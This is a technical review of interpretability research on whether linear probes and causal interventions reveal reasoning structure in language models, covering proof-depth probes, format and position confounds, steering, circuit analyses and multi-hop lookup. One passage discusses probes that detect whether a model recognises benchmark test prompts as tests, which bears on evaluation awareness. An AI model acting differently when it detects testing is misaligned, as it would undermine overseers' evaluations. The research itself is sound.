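A simple way to remove the repetition cue is to score the existing predictions on derived conclusions alone. To test whether the probe reads confidence rather than depth, a researcher could add statements that don't follow from the theory, such as "Erin is blue". These have no depth in the proof, but a probe that reads confidence would probably place them beyond the final conclusion.

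### Model size, word problems and programs

Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models have higher peak scores, especially for distance. At 4 billion parameters, the scores of a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained to reason at length differ only slightly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models learn most of this structure during pretraining, and that later training mainly changes how they use it.

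Larger models in this family also tend to have longer hidden states, so their probes have more parameters. That may explain some of the increase and would also fit the small differences among the 4-billion-parameter models, whose probes are all the same size. Running every model's probe on the same number of dimensions, with the dimensions chosen on training data, would show how much probe size contributes to the increase.

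Zhong and colleagues also tested other language models, including Llama 3.2 3B, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1, and the 32-billion-parameter K2-Think. The middle layers were best in these too, which makes the pattern more general. But all the models received the same theories, so a repetition cue would be present for every one of them.

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems. It comes with worked solutions but no proof graphs, so Zhong and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 mini, turn the solutions into graphs. In one problem, Ernesto is 11 now, and in three years Jayden will be half his age. The graph contains these two facts and three conclusions: Ernesto will be 14, Jayden will be 7, so Jayden is 4 now. They analyzed only longer problems, in which the final answer has a depth of at least 5.

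The scores on GSM8K are generally higher than on ProofWriter and again peak in the middle layers. The sentence-only and word-count baselines are also slightly stronger. Zhong and colleagues attribute both results to GSM8K's statements being more realistic and easier to tell apart. In the problem about Jayden, the facts nearly repeat the question, while the conclusions contain the numbers 14, 7 and 4, which do not appear in the question. A new number is therefore another cue that a statement comes later in the solution.

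For programs, they used TACO, a set of coding problems with reference solutions in Python. They built the graphs automatically, with an edge wherever a statement uses a value from an earlier one or runs inside a loop or condition. This gave 170 programs for training, 30 for development and 60 for testing. The edges are precise, but they describe only one reference program, and a model may solve the same problem in another way.

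### Probing while the model writes

The later experiments come closer to probing reasoning as it happens. The model writes a solution to a problem, and the probes read hidden states from the text up to each of several cutoffs. Zhong and colleagues compare the edges rebuilt from the probes' predictions with those in the correct graph and call the resulting F1 score DAG-F1.

DAG-F1 stays low and almost flat as Qwen3-0.6B writes. It rises modestly for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it starts higher and keeps rising for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Three variants of Qwen3-4B generally rank in the same order by DAG-F1 as by the share of problems they solve, and DAG-F1 tends to change before the share solved does. The match is closest on ProofWriter and looser on GSM8K and TACO.

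These probes are applied to statements where they occur in the model's own text, and the model generally writes a conclusion after its premises, so a probe could predict a statement's depth from its position. A model that writes out more of a correct proof would then have a higher DAG-F1 and would also solve more problems. Zhong and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers from one model, at layer 25 of Qwen3-14B, but this leaves a similar doubt because a hard puzzle can lead to both a wrong answer and a poorly written proof. A baseline given only which statements the model had written, and in what order, would distinguish these effects from a dependency graph encoded in the hidden states.

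### Steering towards the correct graph

Zhong and colleagues also changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B as it wrote, to test whether moving them towards the correct graph would affect its answers. At chosen cutoffs, they found the proof's statements in the text so far and combined the losses of the depth, distance and adjacency probes with equal weights. They then moved the statements' layer-21 hidden states one small step in the direction that reduced this combined loss most. For depth, this moved the deeper statement of a pair along the probe's weights $w$ and the shallower one in the opposite direction.

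The step size is a fixed fraction of the size of the hidden states. Before continuing, the model reprocesses the text it has written, with the altered states in place, so that its later computation is consistent with the change. Zhong and colleagues chose the cutoffs and step sizes on development problems and evaluated them on others, which guards against choosing settings that only happened to work on the evaluation problems.

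An improvement in accuracy would show that the altered states influence the answer. But the alteration depends on the correct graph, so it gives the model information about the solution. Higher accuracy would show that the model can respond to this information, but not that it normally uses the same directions to keep track of a proof.

The paper reports no comparison with a step of the same size in a random direction. Any disturbance may change some answers, and it can correct a wrong one by chance. A stricter comparison would keep the probes, layer and step size but push towards a graph with the same statements in the wrong order. If that helped as much as the correct graph, little of the gain would come from the structure of the proof.

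## Can a linear probe be misled by the format or position of the text?

A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, but it can still read any simple cue in the hidden states, and text format and token position are among the easiest to read. The probes for proof depth, for example, could have scored fairly well just by detecting sentences that repeat earlier text. If format or position always goes together with the label, a high score can't show whether the probe has learned that cue or the property being labelled.

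### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives what must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of some evidence. For each kind, they took 250 questions from a different dataset:

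- LogiQA 2.0 (deduction) has logic questions about a short passage, with four options.
- ARC-Challenge (induction) has science questions with four options.
- αNLI (abduction) gives two observations and two hypotheses that might explain them.

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy on held-out questions.

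A probe for the dataset was necessarily also 100 per cent accurate, because the two labels are the same label under different names. The datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, and any of these differences could produce the score. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two datasets with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, so the number of options is not the only cue.

They also report that a probe given only the number of options got 33.3 per cent right, and they call the number of options an easily exploited feature. But 33.3 per cent is no better than guessing among three datasets. The probe should have reached about 67 per cent, because two options always mean αNLI, and always choosing the same one of the other two datasets when there are four options would be right half the time. The low figure is probably due to an error in that test.

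### Why the accuracy had to fall

To remove the effect of format, Sahoo and colleagues fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicts the hidden state $h$ from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They then trained the probe on the part that the regression could not predict,

$$r = h - \hat h(\text{dataset}, \text{options}, \text{length}).$$

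Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level. The paper concludes that format explains the whole separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the dataset and the label coincide by design. Suppose that Qwen3-14B does mark the kind of reasoning, with one coordinate of the hidden state that is 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. A regression on the dataset would predict this coordinate perfectly:

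| Dataset | Coordinate | Regression's prediction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| αNLI | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The regression would erase a perfect marker of reasoning along with the format. In general, an ordinary regression on the dataset leaves remainders that average zero within each dataset. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a property from hidden states, proves that a linear predictor is then useless. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is convex, the average loss for examples with label $z$ is at least the loss at their mean:

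$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Wr+b,\,z)\mid z\big] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid z]+b,\,z\big).$$

When the mean is the same for every label, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear probe can do better than that. Ridge regression leaves some differences between the means, but they are slight with 250 questions per dataset and a moderate penalty. The drop to chance was therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the model encodes.

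Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations, where they say that the regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest leaving the dataset out of the regression and using only the number of options and the response length. But differences in subject and vocabulary would remain, so a high score would be just as ambiguous as before. They are right to warn against drawing each kind of reasoning from a separate dataset. Their experiment shows that such a design can't show whether a model represents the kinds of reasoning differently, and it doesn't establish whether Qwen3-14B does.

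Even the claim that no geometry remains is too strong. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means prevent only linear predictors from recovering the label, and a nonlinear one may still recover it. Subtracting a dataset's mean shifts all its hidden states together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues estimated that the hidden states vary along about 21 dimensions for LogiQA, 28 for ARC and 34 for αNLI. These differences would survive the subtraction, though they could also come from format.

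### Two further tests of the same model

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. For 42.5 per cent of the solutions, the closest description was that of the intended kind, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They interpret this as a sign that the model reasons in largely the same way across all three. With 750 solutions, however, a difference of nine points is about five standard errors, so the effect, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

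In a steering test, they added a vector to the hidden states at layer 32 that points from the average state for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. They did this on up to 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong. With the vector, it got 40.0 per cent of them right, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random vectors of the same size. If five of the random vectors did at least as well as the chosen one, then

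$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286.$$

The test is too weak to confirm that the geometry plays no part in the model's reasoning, though Sahoo and colleagues take it as confirmation. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0 and 31.7 per cent is little more than one right answer. The smallest p-value the test can give is 1/21, or 0.048, which requires the chosen vector to beat all 20 random ones. If the questions are independent, a vector that truly corrected half of them would beat all 20 in only about three experiments out of ten, so the test would usually miss even a large effect. It also counts only right answers, and a vector could change how the model reasons without correcting its answers.

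### Changing the format and keeping the content

A researcher can learn more by rewriting the same request in another format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) did this with linear probes that distinguish test questions from ordinary chatbot requests. The test questions came from standard benchmarks and the requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. She matched the two groups for text length, trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, and then had another model rewrite the requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

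She trained a second probe on all four combinations of content and format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests, free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Requests, free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Requests, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned almost nothing except format, and making the tone more academic without changing the layout had practically no effect on it. Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. Crossing format with content does rule out format as an explanation, but the second probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter, since both groups of requests come from ShareGPT and neither group of tests does.

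### Position in a chain of thought

In written reasoning, a probe can also use position as a cue, because many labels change regularly between the start and the end of a text. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether a state from a chain of thought leads to the right answer. They tested for this cue with random labels fixed by position (the origin control) and with real labels shuffled within each position (the within-position control).

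Suppose that six of ten states at position 10 lead to the right answer, but only two of ten at position 100. A probe that reads nothing but position ranks every early state above every late one. There are 96 ways to pair a successful state with an unsuccessful one. The probe puts 48 pairs in the right order and 8 in the wrong order, and ties on 40. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

$$\frac{48 + 20}{96} \approx 0.71.$$

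A probe that uses only position gets the same score after the within-position shuffle, because the two positions still have six and two successes, so its selectivity is zero. It could score 1 on the origin control if the two positions had different labels. The origin control therefore measures how well a probe can identify a position, and the within-position control measures how much identifying the position helps with the real labels.

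Mean selectivity against the within-position control was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes used more than positional information.

However, neither control accounts for differences between questions. The AUC pools the states from all the questions in a task, and some questions are harder than others. For LLaMA, 350 of the 9,120 questions had no successful state. A probe that could separate easy questions from hard ones would beat the within-position control even if it couldn't distinguish any two states in the same chain. Scoring each question's states separately would remove this effect.

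### Progress through a solution

Position matters even more when it defines the label. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided written solutions to maths problems into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token belonged to. Guessing would be 10 per cent accurate. Their best probe on Qwen3-4B was 35.9 per cent accurate on solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, the range it was trained on, and 21.2 per cent accurate on longer ones. This "out-of-domain" test changes the length of the solutions but not their subject, which is still maths.

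A probe that predicts progress from token position and a typical solution length would be wrong on unusually long solutions. If most training solutions have about 8,000 tokens, "halfway" is a good prediction for token 4,000, but in a 20,000-token solution that token is only a fifth of the way through. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their labels partly reflect position and expected length, and they don't claim that the probes track progress in the reasoning itself.

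They also compared the probes with a rule that divides a token's position by the average length of solutions to the same benchmark. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best probe was off by 19.2 percentage points on the shorter solutions, and the rule by 23.7. On long solutions from Qwen3-4B, the best probe was off by 13.7 points and the rule by 36.7. The rule is a weak baseline on the long solutions, since always answering "halfway" would be off by about 25 points if the tokens were evenly spread. The best probe was more accurate than that too, so it may use information besides position and typical length. The evidence is thin because it comes from 40 long solutions and the best of six probes.

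### A rule that knows only the length

Some probes can't beat such a rule. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a wrong solution by Qwen3 becomes unrecoverable. They had the model continue each solution from many points. They counted a solution as unrecoverable from the first step after which no tested point led to the right answer in more than 10 per cent of continuations.

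This step tends to come late, with a median of 70 per cent of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. For a solution with $L$ steps, their length rule therefore predicts

$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where they fit the fraction $f$ on other problems. With 21 steps and $f = 0.75$, the rule predicts step 15, and the prediction counts as correct if the true step is between 13 and 17.

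On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step was right 46.3 per cent of the time, while the length rule was right 46.9 per cent of the time. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model, a probe trained on the success rates of the continuations scored 42.9 or 40.5 per cent, depending on its inputs, while the rule scored 50.3 per cent. These probes were small transformers, so lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why they failed to beat the rule.

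The hidden states may still contain some information about the step. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The labels are also noisy, because each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUC was 0.81 on both models and fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after they regressed out five variables describing the solution and problem, such as length and difficulty. Here the regression is informative, because these variables don't determine the label and the score could have fallen much further. The probe scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than a classifier that used only features of the written text.

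### Testing a probe on another task

A probe that works on a new task can't depend entirely on the quirks of one dataset. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each of their probes on the 24 other tasks, and for both models the probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairings. The mean AUC was 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen. Probes trained on the within-position control reached only 0.52 and 0.51 on the corresponding control labels of other tasks, so a shared pattern of positions explains little of the transfer.

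Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type (a mean of 0.71 for LLaMA) than between tasks of different types (0.65). But tasks of the same type can also share a format. The logical and temporal tasks each include three versions of one puzzle, with three, five and seven objects. Pairings between these versions make up 12 of the 92 same-type pairings, and would account for about a third of the difference if the probes averaged 0.80 on them. Probes transferred poorly between arithmetic and the other types in both directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute this to arithmetic's need for multi-step computation, but the arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numeric answers.

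*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for grammatical errors tended to transfer better between datasets with more similar sentence lengths and vocabulary. This held both at the word that decides whether a sentence is grammatical and at the end of the sentence. A probe's success on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence that it detects an abstract property if that dataset resembles the training data.

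### A design that separates the cues

A researcher could compare deduction with abduction by building puzzles of both kinds from the same words. Each puzzle below ends with the question "What else is probably true of Erin?" and offers the same two options, "rough" and "kind".

| Rule | Fact | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| If someone is cold then they are rough. | Erin is cold. | deduction |
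| Someone is rough if they are cold. | Erin is cold. | deduction |
| If someone is rough then they are cold. | Erin is cold. | abduction |
| Someone is cold if they are rough. | Erin is cold. | abduction |

The answer to all four puzzles is "rough". In the deductive puzzles it follows from the rule, and in the abductive ones it would explain why Erin is cold. Swapping "cold" and "rough" throughout gives four more puzzles. The deductive and abductive puzzles then have the same words, answers and clause orders equally often, and the adjective in the fact repeats the rule's first adjective as often as its second. A linear probe can't get the label from the separate words, because the label depends on a combination of the rule's clause order, its first adjective and the fact.

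To remove position as a cue, the researcher could put between zero and five irrelevant sentences before the rule, with each number equally common for both kinds. If the model writes out its reasoning, the researcher can't fix the length in advance, but can compare hidden states at the same position in solutions of equal length. A classifier given only position and length should serve as a baseline. To test the probe out of domain, the researcher could train it on puzzles about people and score it on puzzles about machines, with new adjectives and new phrasings of the rule. The new puzzles need the same balance, or the same surface cue could predict the label in both sets.

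The model can solve all eight puzzles by naming the rule's other adjective, so it doesn't need to distinguish the deductive puzzles from the abductive ones. A chance score would therefore show only that a linear probe can't separate the two types when the task doesn't require the distinction. A high score would show that the hidden states distinguish them, but the model might still solve both in the same way.

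## Does the model use the structure that a probe finds?

Even a probe that relies on no surface cue may read something that has no effect on the model's answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation on purpose. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and made tense useless to some of them by training these only on sentences in the past tense. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present in the models' sentence vectors, where guessing is 50 per cent accurate. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states:

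| Word vectors at the start of training | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |

The probe decodes tense equally well whether or not the model could have used it. Pretrained word vectors account for much of the score, but the probe can still decode tense without them.

In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about the "c", so a network may keep useless information because it has spare capacity. None of these models was a transformer, but transformer layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing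 it, so there is little reason to expect them to discard more.

### Three ways to intervene

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a model uses what a probe reads.

Ablation switches off part of the model, as Hou and colleagues did with attention heads. It does not show what that part was for, and it gives the remaining layers values that never occur in normal operation, which can itself cause errors.

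Patching replaces internal values with those from another input, as in the earlier example of replacing the pair 1 and 3 with 2 and 5. It can test whether the model gives a particular new answer, not just whether it makes errors, but a patched hidden state also carries over the other differences between the two inputs.

Removal starts from the probe itself. If a linear probe reads a property along the direction $w$, the simplest version subtracts that direction from the hidden state:

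$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Removing the probe's direction $w = (1, 0)$ from the representation $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. After this removal, the probe gets the same reading for every input. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses removal to test what language models rely on. For example, it removes part-of-speech information from the representation, passes the rest to the layer that predicts words, and measures how the predictions change. It finds that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property to predict words.

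Removing the component along $w$ also deletes any other information that lies along $w$, so a change in behaviour needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still use the property in a nonlinear form that the removal left intact.

### A transformer that climbs trees

Probes and interventions agree on nearly every step in the best-understood example of a model that uses its intermediate results. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained this model, a small transformer, to find paths in trees. It has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. The input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one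 node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

Each output requires several steps of reasoning. At the root, the model must choose the child that leads to the goal, without writing out any intermediate steps. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model searches upwards from the goal. Every node has only one parent, so this search has only one path to follow, whereas a search downwards would have to try different branches.

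Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 2 → 7, with 1 as the root and 7 as the goal. The model has just read the root and must output 4. The table follows the hidden state of this last token:

| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Node added to the last token's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7 (the goal) |
| 2 | 2 → 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 → 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 → 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 → 4 | 1 (the root) |

The first layer copies the goal to the last token. It also copies the parent in each edge onto the child's token, which lets the head in the second layer find 7 as a child and read its parent, 2, from the same token. Brinkmann and colleagues call heads that do this "deduction heads". In this example, the last token's state now contains the whole chain, so the model can output 4 without another step up the tree by the sixth head.

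Results from linear probes fit this account. At the child's token, a probe for the complete edge has an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's token, the F1 only rises from 0.13 to 0.19, because the parent comes before the child in the input and so can't attend to it. For a probe for the goal at the path tokens, the F1 rises from 0.03 to 1.00.

The stronger evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a form of patching that replaces a value with one that should mean the same thing. If the account is right, the head in layer $\ell$ adds the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs between such trees and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

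$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss and "random" refers to a model that gives all outputs the same score. With invented losses of 0.1 for the model, 2.8 for random outputs and 0.2 after the swap, the result would be 96 per cent. For paths of up to five edges, the measured value was close to 100 per cent. Switching off a head could only have shown that the model needs it, whereas this test also supports a particular claim about what each head contributes.

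### Beyond five edges

The first layer prepares the edges, so only five layers are left for climbing. In general, a model of this kind with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ edges at the last token. For longer paths, it climbs from several places at once, using tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each one starts from a different node and collects a different part of the tree. If a register token holds A → E → B and the last token holds B → C → G, the model can join them at B and move up several edges in one layer.

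A linear probe recovered the pieces from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 of 92.82 per cent. To test whether the model uses them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the states of these tokens with states from other trees. The replacement had no effect on paths of up to four edges, hardly any at five, and a large effect on longer paths. The model therefore uses the stored pieces in hard problems but not in easy ones, a difference that the probe's F1 doesn't measure.

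The model also has a fallback for long paths, in which the last two heads favour the current node's non-leaf children. Each edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except that edges from the current node don't lower their children. Suppose the current node is 1 and its children are 4, which has an edge to 9, and 5, which is a leaf. The edge to 9 raises the score of 4, while the score of 5 doesn't change. The model therefore prefers 4 without using the goal's position. This works well on long paths because they leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches.

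The account is incomplete for paths of more than five edges, where causal scrubbing explains the first four heads but not the last two. The detailed analysis is also limited to inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, though the model was trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models solve such problems in a similar way.

A model that writes out its steps may need fewer layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on the same kind of task, where the model can write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

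### Four facts in a row

The tree task gives the model all the edges in its input. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, studied chains of facts that a model has to remember from training. They trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" This is a 2-hop question because answering it takes two facts. The larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations.

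After training on about two million 4-hop questions, the model answered new ones perfectly. With half as many, its accuracy was 6.3 per cent. Yao and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the person reached after each hop. Each hop leads to one of 100 people, so guessing is 1 per cent accurate. The probes could consistently recover all four people only at the last token before the answer.

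For the intervention, they chose pairs of questions whose reasoning chains differ at only one hop. They patched the last token's state from one question into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

A shorter example shows why this reveals timing. Suppose that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and Robert's teacher is Anna. In the second question, two other relations lead from Jennifer through Paul to Anna. If the patch comes after the model has found Robert but before it has found Anna, the model will look up Paul's teacher and probably get someone other than Anna. If the patch comes after the second lookup, both states already contain Anna, so the answer stays the same. The patch should therefore change the answer only in the layers between where the model finds Robert and where it uses him to look up Anna.

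The results match this prediction. Changing the 1-hop person had its strongest effect in the first layer and little effect in higher layers. Changing the 2-hop person mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and the 3-hop and 4-hop people mattered in successively higher layers.

The patch alone doesn't prove that the first layer stores Robert. A state that stored only the word "instructor" could produce the same error, because the two questions use different relations. But a linear probe can't look up Jennifer's instructor from a name and a relation stored separately, so a high probe score suggests that the model has already looked up the answer. Together, the patch and the probes make a good case for step-by-step lookup in this model.

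Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ that a $k$-hop question requires, for the worst choice of relations and on the assumption that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the starting person:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8\,p\,d\,H},$$

with $p$ bits of precision, hidden states of length $d$ and $H$ heads per layer. They suggest that lookup across successive layers may therefore be unavoidable. But for the smallest GPT-2, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 16-bit numbers, the right-hand side is $k$ divided by about 1.2 million. The bound concerns how depth must grow for very long chains, and it doesn't explain why this model used successive layers for four hops.

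### When the answer appears first

Large pretrained models don't always show the same order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on real-world questions of two to four hops. It used only questions for which the model got both the final answer and each fact involved right.

They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that needs no trained probe. It inserts a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. They then checked which of the chain's entities appeared in the description. The table gives the average earliest layer at which an entity appeared in the unfiltered descriptions. The "subject" is the entity that the question starts from.

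| Hops | GPT-J, first intermediate entity at the subject | GPT-J, answer at the last token | Llama 3, first intermediate entity at the subject | Llama 3, answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a 4-hop question appears at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity appears at the subject. At the last token, the order of the hops is reversed. The first, second and third intermediate entities appear at layers 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08 on average, and the answer appears at layer 4.24. If the model found each entity from the one before, the answer should appear last.

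Liu and colleagues report that the inversion becomes more common with more hops and is absent with two, which would explain why earlier studies of 2-hop questions missed it. The averages for GPT-J are less clear. With three hops, its answer appears slightly before the second intermediate entity, but with four hops it appears after all three intermediate entities. The 4-hop figures for GPT-J are based on only 42 questions, compared with 275 for Llama 3.

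Patchscopes uses no trained probe, but it still has the capacity problem because the model itself decodes the state into text. Given a state that represents only Leonardo DiCaprio, the model may generate a description of him as an American actor. If the United States is the next entity in the chain, it then counts as decodable, although the model may have retrieved it only while generating the description. Liu and colleagues filter out noisy descriptions from the lower layers, but similarity between descriptions can't show when the model retrieved a fact.

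An early answer could also be a guess from the wording. A question that ends by asking for an official language makes "English" a likely answer whatever the subject is. A researcher could check this by changing the subject and counting how often the old answer still appears. Yao and colleagues' model was less able to guess this way because its facts were random.

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall likely answers early and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. To test whether this early recall, which they call an "intuition-like signal", influences the output, they added noise to the subject and patched the resulting internal values into normal runs. In GPT-J, patches in the lower layers had stronger effects at the last tokens than at the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama 3, patches had much weaker effects at the last tokens than at the subject. The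 early answer may therefore have little effect on the output in Llama 3, where the inversion is clearest.

That test would miss a guess based on the wording alone, because neither the noise in the subject nor the patch would change the guess. The study is good evidence against treating hop order as a general rule, but it doesn't establish that these models reach their answers without intermediate steps.

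### Thirteen attention heads

*A Implies B* (2024) starts with interventions instead of a probe to look for a circuit, a set of model parts that together carry out a task. Its logic puzzles look like this: A or B implies C, and D implies E. A is true, B is false and D is true. What is the truth value of C? After a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof that should begin with A, the fact that makes C true. If the question asked about E, the proof should begin with D.

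The researchers ran both questions and patched the outputs of individual heads from one run into the other. They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the model's score for A minus its score for D before it turns scores into probabilities. In Gemma 2 9B, they found four families of heads:

- Rule-locating heads find the rule that leads to C. One of them gives its conclusion more than 85 per cent of its attention on average.
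- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the place where the model begins its answer.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact. One gives it around 60 per cent of its attention within the puzzle.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that should begin the proof. One gives it about 80 per cent.

To test whether these 13 heads are enough, the researchers let them work normally on the question about C and fixed all other heads at their values for the question about E. They then left out one family at a time:

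| Heads that work normally | Logit difference, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

At −1, the model prefers D as strongly as it normally prefers A. The 13 heads restore almost all of the normal preference, but no three of the four families can do so alone.

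Another test, similar in precision to causal scrubbing, swaps the two rules in the text. The swap does not change the answer, but a head that locates rules should attend to the wrong position if it receives the key vectors from before the swap. As predicted, the keys with the strongest effects belonged to the rule-locating heads.

*A Implies B* describes the models as "lazy" because they seem to do most of the computation only after the question appears. The main experiment can't establish this because its two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so patching can't reveal any earlier computation. Additional tests that change the truth values of the facts are more relevant, and in these the fact-processing heads again had the strongest effects.

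Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B contain similar families of heads, although the larger Gemma works more in parallel and has extra heads for "and" and "or". Three-layer transformers that were trained on the puzzles mixed the steps together more. These results cover only one short type of puzzle and the first word of the proof, and the researchers leave longer chains to future work. But the finding that a few specialised heads can carry out the decisive steps strengthens the concern about MechanisticProbe's averaging over heads.

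### When the intervention learns the task

Some causal methods also have the capacity problem because they train part of the intervention. These methods test whether a network implements a given algorithm, such as "select the two smallest numbers, then take the larger". The selected pair may not sit in any particular part of the hidden state $h$, so researchers train an invertible alignment map $\phi$ that rewrites $h$ as new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the pair.

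To test the map, they run the network on two lists, $x$ = 7, 3, 9, 1 and $x'$ = 8, 5, 2, 6. They replace the pair's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, convert the result back and let the network finish:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_{\text{pair}}(x'),\; z_{\text{rest}}(x)\big), \qquad z = \phi(h).$$

The algorithm would now select from 2 and 5, so the network should output 5. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network produces the predicted output. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the outputs match, so a flexible map can supply structure that the network lacks.

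Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
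- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the second condition holds for the last token in GPT-type models. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third conditions can fail in some settings.

The theorem holds roughly because the map $\phi$ is so flexible. Suppose the network counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, and never selects a pair. Since every list has its own hidden state, $\phi$ can still assign each state a coordinate for its two smallest numbers. The mixed coordinates after a swap need not come from any real list, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send them to a state that makes the network output 5, which exists by the third condition. The swap then succeeds even though the network never used a pair.

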